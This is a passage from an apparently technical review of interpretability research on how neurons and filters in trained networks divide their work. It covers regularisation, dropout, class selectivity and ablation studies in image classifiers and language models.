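Dixit and colleagues then calculated how strongly each pair of filters' maps correlated and grouped the filters with an algorithm that finds communities in networks. They ignored the sign of the correlation, so a filter that brightens the hair could share a group with one that darkens it. Removing whole groups had the following effects in their example images:

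| Group removed | Effect on the face |
|---|---|
| Brown hair | The hair became blond |
| Blond hair | The hair became brown |
| Teeth | An open smile became a smile with closed lips |
| Eyes and teeth | The lips closed, but a dark patch covered the eye region |

The changes occurred where the maps had been strong, which supports using such maps to select filters. But Dixit and colleagues report neither the average size of the effects nor a comparison with random groups of the same number of filters. They suggest that the generator has separate groups of filters for the two hair colours. A simpler possibility is that one group darkens the hair region and the other lightens it, so removing one leaves the effect of the other.

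They also say that the network adapted to the loss of the teeth, and they attribute the realistic result to training against the second network. But no weights changed after the removal. The remaining filters may already have been drawing closed lips, with the missing group adding teeth on top. This would also explain why the eyes failed, if no other filters were drawing a plausible alternative.

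### Why some neurons keep to a region

The networks in these studies differ in their inputs, and so do the methods that researchers used to draw the maps.

| Network | Input | What the map shows | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobson's circle classifier | raw coordinates | gradient of the loss | one side of the circle, for most neurons |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues' coordinate network | 208 waves | sum entering the neuron | waves in early layers, colours and edges later |
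| Padmanabhan and colleagues' video network | frame number | estimated reach of a kernel | edges, textures and colours across the frame |
| Kumar and colleagues' ReLU skull network | raw coordinates and distance from the centre | activation | skull shapes with fine patterns |
| Dixit and colleagues' face generator | random numbers | average effect on each pixel | parts of the face in early layers |

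One explanation is that the form of the input decides the matter. With raw coordinates, a first-layer ReLU neuron is on in a half-plane. With Fourier features, the sum that enters it is a mixture of waves:

$$u_j(x) = b_j + \sum_k \bigl[a_{jk}\cos(2\pi f_k \cdot x) + c_{jk}\sin(2\pi f_k \cdot x)\bigr]$$

Here $f_k$ sets the frequency and direction of wave $k$, and $a_{jk}$ and $c_{jk}$ are the neuron's weights. Every wave covers the whole image at constant strength, so a neuron whose weight is mostly on one wave is active in stripes across the image. The wave patterns that XINC found in the coordinate network's early layers are consistent with this explanation, and so are the repeating boundaries that Humayun and colleagues saw with periodic inputs.

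A first-layer neuron with periodic inputs can still be localised. Suppose a neuron adds ten cosine waves, with 1, 2 and so on up to 10 cycles across the picture, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −5. The waves all peak at the centre, where they add up to 10, and largely cancel elsewhere. The neuron is active only within 0.028 picture widths of the centre, a band that covers less than 6% of the picture. This localisation depends on the ten weights being in the right proportions, whereas a half-plane neuron is active on only one side of a line whatever its weights are.

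Giving a network raw coordinates does not guarantee neurons that each affect only one region. The ReLU skull network received raw coordinates, yet its neurons showed patterns across the whole skull. It also received the distance from the centre, which lets a first-layer neuron be active inside an oval instead of a half-plane. Deeper neurons can combine earlier ones into almost any pattern, so the choice of input should matter less with depth. This is an inference from the geometry and from networks that differ in many other ways. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not also train their coordinate network on raw coordinates, so their results cannot be used to tell how much of the spread comes from the waves.

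A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it tends to respond to a feature wherever that feature occurs. But the network's wiring can still make a kernel's effect depend on position. NeRV enlarges its images by moving numbers from different channels into neighbouring pixels. When it enlarges by a factor of four, each block of 4 by 4 pixels takes its values from 16 channels, so a kernel that feeds one channel supplies only one pixel per block directly. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that some first-layer kernels cannot affect certain pixels at all. These gaps form a regular lattice because of the wiring, rather than because the network has learned to specialise.

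The face generator's regional maps may also reflect content more than position. Mouths tend to appear in the lower middle of portraits, so a filter that draws teeth will seem tied to that area even if it would draw them anywhere. But the first layer of a standard generator has separate weights for each position on a small initial grid, so the generator's filters can also learn fixed positions. Training the generator on faces placed at random in the frame would help to separate the two explanations, because the map of a filter that draws teeth would move with the mouth, while the map of a filter tied to a position would not.

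## Experiments that change how the network is trained

Studying a trained network, even by ablating its neurons, can show how it divides the work but not whether a different division would have worked as well. For example, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing class-specific neurons in a trained audio model harmed classification more than silencing random ones. That model relied on its class-specific neurons, but another model might do equally well without any. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it present. Researchers can instead train several networks that differ in one respect. If only one training method concentrates the work in a few neurons, that method is part of the cause. If networks with concentrated work perform as well as networks with evenly spread work,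 the task does not require either division.

### Penalties on weights

Dixit and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained ten networks for each configuration, using an L2 penalty (weight decay), an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights), or no penalty. Accuracy exceeded 90% in every configuration. They then calculated each hidden neuron's Shapley value for accuracy.

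In networks with 200 hidden neurons that were regularised with an L1 or L2 penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, about 10% for ten digits. The effect was stronger for L1 than for L2. The same removal reduced accuracy to about 50% in the unregularised networks. Removing the other 160 neurons instead did not reduce accuracy in the regularised networks and reduced it only a little in the unregularised ones. The work was therefore divided unevenly even without a penalty, since a fifth of the neurons was nearly enough to maintain accuracy.

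Dixit and colleagues conclude that unregularised networks are more robust to internal failure. This is true if the most important neurons fail. If neurons fail at random and their contributions add up, losing 10 of 200 removes 5% of the total on average, however the network divides the work. In a network that concentrates the work in a few neurons, most of these failures would have little effect, but a few would be serious.

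The L2 result fits the theory that weight decay acts as an L1 penalty on each neuron's strength and so eliminates weak neurons. But weight decay costs the same whether one neuron does a job or several copies share it. An L1 penalty on the weights discourages copies. If it covers both layers and the neurons are ReLUs, rescaling a neuron's weights can reduce its penalty to

$$\min_{c>0}\left(c\,\|w\|_1 + \frac{|v|}{c}\right) = 2\sqrt{|v|\,\|w\|_1}$$

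where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights. For a neuron with one incoming weight and a strength of 1, this is 2. Four copies that each supply a quarter of the contribution cost 1 each, or 4 in total. The square root makes this a penalty with a power below 1, the type that Nakhleh and Nowak studied because it favours concentration. This may be why L1 concentrated the work more than L2 did.

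The index of distributed computation fell as the hidden layer grew, even without an L1 or L2 penalty, so these penalties cannot be the only cause of unevenness. Adding either penalty lowered the index further. Idle neurons also lower the index, so a lower value in a wider network does not necessarily mean that fewer neurons are working.

Dixit and colleagues calculated separate Shapley values for each digit in networks of 100 hidden neurons. With L1 regularisation, a few hub neurons contributed strongly to several digits, rather than one neuron specialising in each digit, and most other neurons contributed very little. In unregularised networks, some neurons helped with certain digits and harmed others, and these effects can cancel out in an overall score.

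The index also differed between digits, with the highest value for 9 and the lowest for 1. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the complex curves of a 9 and the straight line of a 1. Another possible reason is that the network has to distinguish 9 from similar digits. In networks with 50 hidden neurons, the contributions to visually similar digits such as 4 and 9 were the most strongly correlated.

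The output biases also complicate the comparison between digits. When all hidden neurons are set to zero, only these biases remain, so the network gives the same answer for every image. It then gets every example of that one digit right, so the neurons' Shapley values for that digit add up to roughly zero. A continuous measure, such as the probability the network assigns to the correct digit, would reduce this problem.

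### When large weights indicate large contributions

Engineers who want to shrink a network often delete the neurons with the smallest weights, assuming these matter least. Dixit and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number the task needed, and it rose in wider networks. With a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every width.

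They suggest that every neuron contributes in a network that is only just large enough, but that in a wider one a subset can dominate and accumulate large weights. Penalties strengthen this pattern by shrinking the other neurons' weights. Rescaling may also play a part, because a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 contributes as much as one with two weights of 1, but its average weight is 5.05 instead of 1. Weight decay removes such differences by balancing the incoming and outgoing weights. In an unregularised network, multiplying the sizes of the two weights would probably give a better guide to a neuron's contribution than averaging them.

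*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that weight size was a useful guide to a filter's importance in a much larger network. The network was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise 365 types of places. The sum of a filter's absolute weights was related both to how much overall accuracy fell when the filter was removed and to the largest fall for any single class.

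### The optimiser matters too

The effect of a penalty depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient calculated on small batches of examples. Adam also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a network with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They counted a filter as inactive if its activation was practically zero at every position of every training image. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs.

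| Optimiser | L2 penalty | Inactive filters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 0% | 11.3% |
| SGD | 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Adam | none | 3% | 11.0% |
| Adam | 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% |

Two networks had the same test error of 10.5%, although 71% of the filters were idle in one and none were idle in the other. The task therefore did not require such an uneven division of work.

Mehta and colleagues propose that filters become inactive when the penalty outweighs the task's gradient, which is most likely for filters that respond to few images. Adam appears to produce more of these selective filters than SGD. Adam also divides each gradient by its typical size, which amplifies an L2 penalty when the task's gradient is small. Shrinking the weights separately, after each Adam step, avoids this amplification. With that change, the share of inactive filters fell from about 70% to 40%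 at similar accuracy.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests this explanation in a language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on short stories with Adam and an L2 penalty. One version made the penalty on each neuron proportional to the size of that neuron's gradient, while keeping the average penalty the same. This removed 95% of the nearly unused neurons and made the model more tolerant of random deletions. The loss on new text fell by 0.007 to 0.014 in every run. The nearly unused neurons were therefore largely due to the mismatch between penalty and gradient.

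### Dropout spreads the work

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. If it keeps each neuron with probability $\theta$ and multiplies the remaining activations by $1/\theta$, the average output stays the same but varies from step to step. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, show that for a squared loss and a network with one hidden layer of linear neurons, this variation adds a penalty of

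$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of neuron $i$, and the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to equal size. They prove that all neurons have equal strength in any optimal network. Squaring the strengths makes it cheaper to share a job among copies, as the table shows for neurons with a single incoming weight.

| Training method | Penalty on strength s | One neuron of strength 1 | Four copies of strength 1/4 |
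|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on weights | 2√s | 2 | 4 |
| Weight decay | s | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout of 50% | s² | 1 | 0.25 |

Experiments on real networks, whose neurons are nonlinear, suggest the same. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout makes the incoming weights of hidden neurons gather in a few directions, as they would if several neurons did similar jobs. Zhou and colleagues added 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Removing a single filter from that layer then did less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer filters matched a recognisable concept. However, single filters in the preceding layer became more important to particular classes, so some of the specialisation seems to have moved there. Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

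Dropout gives a network only limited protection against losing neurons. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), networks trained on MNIST with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout lost little training accuracy when up to the same share of their neurons was ablated. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network needs only enough copies of its information to survive the dropout used in training. They also found that batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's values over a batch of examples, consistently made image classifiers more robust to ablation.

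### Wider layers

Adding neurons to a layer can create more than one kind of spare capacity. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, distinguish prunable neurons, whose removal barely changes the output, from redundant neurons, whose activations are combinations of those of other neurons in the layer. A redundant neuron need not be prunable. Suppose two neurons always have an activation of 1, and their outgoing weights are 101 and −99. Together they contribute 2, which one neuron could supply, but deleting either shifts the output by about 100. A large leave-one-out score therefore does not show that a neuron carries unique information.

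Casper and colleagues varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter to four times the standard size. In almost all cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable neurons, redundant neurons or both. To measure prunability, they removed units at random until 20% of the network's answers changed, counting each position in a filter's output as a separate unit.

Idle neurons alone could not produce this growth in prunability. Suppose a network can lose a random 30 of its 100 neurons. If we add 100 idle neurons, it can lose about 60 of 200, because about half of the removed neurons will be the idle ones we added. Growth beyond this doubling suggests that the wider networks also spread the work more evenly or had more backups.

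In AlexNets trained without explicit regularisation, the form of the spare capacity depended on the starting weights. As width grew, small starting weights led to more prunable neurons, while larger ones led to more redundant neurons. Both kinds of network kept their accuracy. Prunability and redundancy also increased with width in AlexNets that had memorised random labels, so neither is a sign that a network has learned something general.

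Dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these trends, which seems to conflict with the MNIST results. The random-removal test would miss much of the concentration that Dixit and colleagues found, because idle neurons do not change the share of neurons that a network can lose. Idle neurons would still count as redundant, but weight decay may have left few of them in the AlexNets tested. Casper and colleagues trained these networks by gradient descent with momentum, a form of SGD, and Mehta and colleagues found no inactive filters when they used SGD with a moderate penalty.

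### Training for or against class selectivity

A more direct experiment is to reward or punish a property of the neurons themselves. Leavitt and Morcos did this with class selectivity, which they measure for each filter as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They averaged the index over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, multiplied the result by a constant $\alpha$, and subtracted it from the loss. A negative $\alpha$ trains the network against selectivity and a positive one trains for it. They excluded the output layer because it has to distinguish the classes. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

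Ordinary training had produced more selectivity than the networks needed:

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
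| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | about 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Training for selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strongest setting for ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos found that neither dead neurons nor neurons that were silent for most inputs explained the drop.

A penalty on selective neurons could lead a network to spread the same information over combinations of neurons instead. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, so not all of the selectivity had moved from single neurons into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed nearly constant, so most of the selectivity there may have moved into combinations.

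These results do not show that the networks divided the work evenly, because they concern how neurons respond rather than how much they contribute. A neuron with low class selectivity can also still have a clear function. For example, a neuron that responds equally to five of ten classes because all five contain wheels has a selectivity index of only 0.38, although "wheel detector" would describe it well.

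Robustness matters as well as accuracy. Meta AI (2020) reports in a blog post about the research that lower selectivity made networks more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images manipulated to fool them. The best level of selectivity therefore depends on the conditions in which the network has to work.

Training can also produce selective neurons without rewarding selectivity itself. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), neurons that received sound divided into frequency channels kept broad input weights after ordinary training. Adding a sparsity penalty drove most weights to zero, and each neuron's remaining inputs fell within a limited frequency band, though the bands were still broad and overlapped. Localised neurons may therefore result from the training method as well as from the data.

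### Selectivity in the first epochs

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined why networks learn so much class selectivity if they can do with less. They tracked ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, as it learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell within a few epochs in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

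They then applied a strong penalty against selectivity to the early and intermediate layers, with $\alpha = -20$. Networks trained with the penalty from the start performed significantly worse than ordinary ones. Starting the penalty after one to five epochs did little harm. When the penalty applied only during the first few epochs, the networks took more than 20 epochs to recover.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons offer a crude shortcut while the network is still nearly linear, letting later layers use class information from earlier ones until the network learns something better. The activations of early and late layers were much more similar in the first epochs than afterwards, which supports this explanation. If so, the selectivity that remains in a trained network is partly left over from early training.

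The experiment does not fully separate the effect of losing selectivity from the disruption caused by such a strong penalty. With $\alpha = -1$, applying the penalty from the start of training made little difference, and Leavitt and Morcos had improved accuracy with a penalty of that size on a smaller network. Applying an equally strong early penalty to an unrelated property would help show whether selectivity itself is what matters.

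Ablations during training give partial support. In early and intermediate layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, although the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of these layers. But removing random neurons from these layers did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage of training.

### From small classifiers to language models

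Results from small classifiers may not hold for large models, because unevenness depends on how much spare capacity the task leaves. A network with 200 neurons for classifying ten handwritten digits has far more room for idle neurons than one with barely enough capacity for its task. Mehta and colleagues found that Adam with an L2 penalty left about 70% of filters inactive on CIFAR-10 and 47% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, the effect disappeared. When they trained the network on computer-drawn images of 30 types of object, 70% of filters were inactive with a plain background and 57% with the same objects on a cluttered background.

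*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that recent open language models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout, and finds that models trained without it were more capable and easier to edit. Dropout's tendency to spread work among neurons may therefore be irrelevant to many current models. Many language models also use smooth alternatives to the ReLU, for which the rescaling argument about weight decay does not hold exactly. Class selectivity has no obvious equivalent in a model that predicts the next word, because there is no short list of classes for a neuron to respond to.

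In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), training with an L1 penalty on activations at the recommended strength left more than 30% of the neurons in the feedforward layers inactive. A neuron counted as inactive if it stayed at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens (words or parts of words), so a neuron that responds only to something very rare could also count. Performance did not clearly suffer, although preliminary tests suggested that reducing the number of inactive neurons could improve it.

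*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied weight decay in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Stronger decay produced more weights close to zero. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 also improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.63 to 14.83, but too much decay harmed the model. The near-zero weights may be spread evenly over a layer, leaving every neuron still working, so the result does not show whether weight decay concentrates work in fewer neurons in a large model, as it did on MNIST.

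Researchers can also train a language model with mostly zero weights to make its parts easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in such a model that responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", while "is" and "are" push its input strongly below zero. One well-chosen neuron cannot show how common such neurons are, or whether ordinary training would have produced a similar one. Finding out would require matched models trained with and without the restriction, preferably several of each, because the random starting weights can change which neurons do the work. Leavitt and Morcos could train 20 networks per setting because their classifiers were small, but training that many large language models would be extremely expensive.

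## Experiments that remove neurons from trained image classifiers

Studies that remove neurons from large photograph classifiers seem to conflict, mostly because they differ in how they chose the neurons, how many they removed at once and which accuracy they measured. Zhou and colleagues removed filters one at a time from AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 types of places, and overall accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. Ghorbani and Zou worked with Inception-v3, a deeper classifier with 17,216 filters that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random did not change its accuracy.

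### Random filters and chosen filters

If 20 of the 17,216 filters are critical, a random sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The random control therefore shows that typical filters are dispensable and that removing 20 filters does not in itself ruin the network. It does not show how much damage removing each chosen filter alone would do. The network lost an average of 3.6 points per filter when the first ten were removed, but part of that loss may occur only when several of them are missing together.

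Such interactions seem to matter. In tests on four individual classes, Ghorbani and Zou found critical filters more effectively with Shapley values than with leave-one-out scores. They had to remove 30 filters chosen by Shapley value to reduce the overall accuracy of Inception-v3 to chance, compared with about twice as many chosen by conductance.

The filters with the highest values tend to be in the early layers and to respond to general features, such as light against dark or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. Some important filters in later layers respond to how colourful or crowded an image is. Features like these help identify many kinds of object, and later layers build on the output of early filters. Morcos and colleagues also found that removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones in three networks.

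The replacement value may account for part of the collapse. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each filter's output with its mean. Morcos and colleagues found that this did significantly more damage than replacing it with zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, possibly because a ReLU filter that is off for most images often outputs zero but seldom outputs its mean. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Replacing the outputs of 20 random filters with their means did no harm in Inception-v3, so the method does not always cause damage, but it could still exaggerate the importance of particular filters.

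Morcos and colleagues also removed neurons in random order until none were left in the layers under test, and plotted accuracy against the share removed. As in the tests with dropout, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because memorising should occupy more of a network's capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to affect a neuron the network uses.

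The same pattern appeared among 200 networks that had all learned the true labels of CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images tolerated removals better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks trained with varying settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. However, the curves average over random removal orders, so they cannot show which neurons matter.

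### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class selectivity identifies important neurons by comparing each neuron's selectivity with the rise in test loss when they removed that neuron alone. They used the selectivity index that Leavitt and Morcos later built into a training penalty. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect on the loss. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less.

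Depth explains some of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises towards the output, while the damage from removals falls, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. But when Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation within each layer, it was still negative in some, mainly early ones, and there was no relationship in later layers. Mutual information, which can also be high for neurons that carry information about several classes, predicted the damage no better than selectivity did. They concluded that methods that focus on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

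There is also an arithmetical reason to expect little overall damage from selective neurons. Suppose a ReLU filter is active only on images of one class. Setting it to zero changes nothing on any other image, so it can affect accuracy only for that class. With $K$ equally common classes, the fall in overall accuracy is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}$$

Removing a filter that only one class uses can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test images. This is 10 percentage points for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 0.27 points for 365 types of places and 0.1 points for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The limit doesn't apply to a filter that detects edges, because many classes can use it. Real filters are rarely perfectly selective, but a measure that averages over all classes will tend to rank specialized filters low even when one class depends on them entirely.

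Redundancy can also hide the importance of selective neurons. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the weak link between selectivity and importance in 2018 when they removed single neurons, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several together. The type of selectivity matters too. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing filters that strongly preferred edges at a particular angle harmed accuracy more than removing filters with a weak preference. A filter can strongly prefer one angle and still respond to many classes.

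### Damage to a single class

Zhou and colleagues responded to these results by measuring accuracy separately for each class. Removing a filter in AlexNet that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class.

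A large loss of accuracy on one class barely changes the average. If accuracy falls by 50 points for one of 365 classes and stays the same for the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Gains on other classes can offset even that small drop, since removing a filter usually improves accuracy slightly on a few classes.

Taking the largest drop among hundreds of classes also exaggerates the effect, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. Suppose that removing an irrelevant filter changes the outcome for 10 of the 200 test images in each class, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. A typical class would gain or lose about 1.6 percentage points, but the worst of the 365 would lose about 5. Random variation of this size could account for a good share of the smaller drops. It cannot explain drops of 23% or 50%, and the most damaged classes were also ones in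 which the object the filter responds to most strongly matters.

Researchers disagree about how well selectivity predicts this damage. Zhou and colleagues call it a good predictor of a filter's importance to individual classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses both studies, puts the strength of the correlation at about 0.22 and describes it as relatively weak. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation. According to the review, some highly selective filters were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity can therefore suggest which class to test, but researchers still have to remove the filter to find out whether it matters.

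Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested groups of filters in VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier trained on the same 365 types of places. They ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given scene. For ski resorts, the top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of removing or keeping the top 20.

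| Filters removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy on all scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort column shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, weighting the two groups equally. This makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%. The equal weighting also makes the last row more convincing, because a damaged network that called every image a ski resort would score only 50%.

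The pattern held for the other scenes. Averaged over the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important filters reduced single-class accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6%. Bau and colleagues chose the filters on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate ones, so these results do not come from selecting filters that happened to matter for the test images.

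Few of these filters can matter to only one scene. The 365 scenes have 20 top filters each, which makes 7,300 in total, so each of the 512 filters is in the top 20 for about 14 scenes on average. A snow filter, for example, may matter for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. In the table, removing the ski resort filters lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 points, more than twice what the complete loss of one scene could cause, so it must also have harmed other scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the filters important to many scenes matched recognisable concepts better than those important to one scene or none.

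Ghorbani and Zou found similar groups in Inception-v3. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then calculated Shapley values for the rest based on accuracy on one class. For carousels, removing the top ten of these filters reduced accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. When filters were chosen by conductance instead, accuracy fell only to 64% and 40%. Removing the filters critical to a class left overall accuracy intact, but partly because the generally useful filters had already been excluded. The ski resort experiment had no such exclusion, so it is stronger evidence that a group can be critical for one class while mattering little overall.

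A filter's importance also depends on the test images and the measure of performance. Ghorbani and Zou studied a smaller network that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate on Black women. They calculated each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on a balanced set of faces and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original type of data fell only slightly. In Inception-v3, the filters' Shapley values for ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for the success of an attack that altered images to fool the network.

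### What each filter contributes to one prediction

Accuracy on one class is still an average over many images. Melander and colleagues used a method called CODEC (contribution decomposition) to study single predictions in ResNet-50. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they used integrated gradients to calculate how much each filter contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class. They then added up each filter's contributions over all positions in the image.

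Contributions were more concentrated than activations in every layer examined, and their concentration increased with depth. The following invented example shows how this can happen.

| Filter | Activation | Change in score per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Hoyer index is 0.17 for the activations and 0.79 for the contributions. All four filters are active, but B has by far the largest effect, which is to lower the score. Contributions could be more even than activations if the least active filters had the strongest effects, so the result in ResNet-50 was not mathematically guaranteed.

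Melander and colleagues found that a highly active filter in a trained image classifier can work against the network's own answer. In early layers, filters with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. In later layers, the sizes of the two were much less closely related, and more filters mainly supported or mainly opposed the answer. They suggest that early filters need both effects in order to cancel out the strong correlations between neighbouring edges and textures.

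These contributions measure a filter's effect on the winning class's score, not on that class's lead over the others. A filter that adds 5 to both the winning score and the runner-up's contributes strongly by this measure but doesn't help decide between them. Melander and colleagues also tried a contrastive target, which compares the winning class with others, and found contributions just as sparse.

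### From contributions to groups of filters

CODEC's next step is to find filters that contribute together. For each layer, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers from a few components. The list $c$ holds the contributions of all the filters in the layer for one image, and the autoencoder approximates it as

$$c \approx \sum_k z_k\, m_k$$

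Each $m_k$ is a mode, a fixed list of weights with one entry per filter. The loading $z_k$ measures how strongly the mode is present in that image, and the autoencoder sets small loadings to zero. If a mode has weights of 0.8 for one filter, 0.5 for another and zero for the rest, the two filters contribute together in that proportion whenever the mode is present. The autoencoder had three times as many modes as filters, and its approximation captured 85% of the variation in contributions on average.

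The autoencoder did not receive class labels, but many modes appeared mainly in images of one class. Modes built from contributions matched classes more closely than single filters did, and more closely than modes built from activations, especially in intermediate layers. Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions for these modes, so a mode shows which filters support an answer together but not which filters oppose it.

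They then tested the modes by removing filters. For each class, they picked the mode whose loadings best matched it and ranked the filters by their weights in that mode. They removed the top-ranked filters in the ablation test and kept only those filters in the preservation test. Removing 2% of the filters for the black widow spider class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on others largely unchanged. A network that kept only the selected filters could still recognise black widows accurately, but no other class.

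Across the 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer removals when groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. This supports the view that contributions are a better guide than activations to what a filter does. The experiment didn't compare CODEC with ranking filters by their ablation effects, as Bau and colleagues did, so it doesn't show that CODEC finds better groups than that method. The modes and the accuracy figures both came from ImageNet's validation images, which may make the groups look slightly more effective than they would on new photographs.

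Melander and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them. Contributions were again sparser than activations, but removing groups had less effect than in ResNet-50. Even disabling a whole block of neurons usually lowered performance by only about 10%, because a parallel path carries information around the block.

In the deeper half of the transformer, activation could even be misleading. When Melander and colleagues removed the features that were most active together for a class, performance fell more on other classes than on that class. They infer that some features that represent a class work against it in the output. An interpreter who looked only at activations would probably have described these features as evidence for the class.

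### How far the studies agree

A simple imaginary network could produce nearly all of these results. Suppose it recognises 100 equally common classes and has 100 filters that each serve one class and have no substitute. One filter does all the class-specific work on any given image, so contributions to each prediction are fully concentrated. Removing that filter destroys accuracy on its class but lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Averaged over all images, the 100 filters contribute equally, and the index of distributed computation is 1. If the network also has an edge filter that every class needs, removing that filter reduces overall accuracy to chance.

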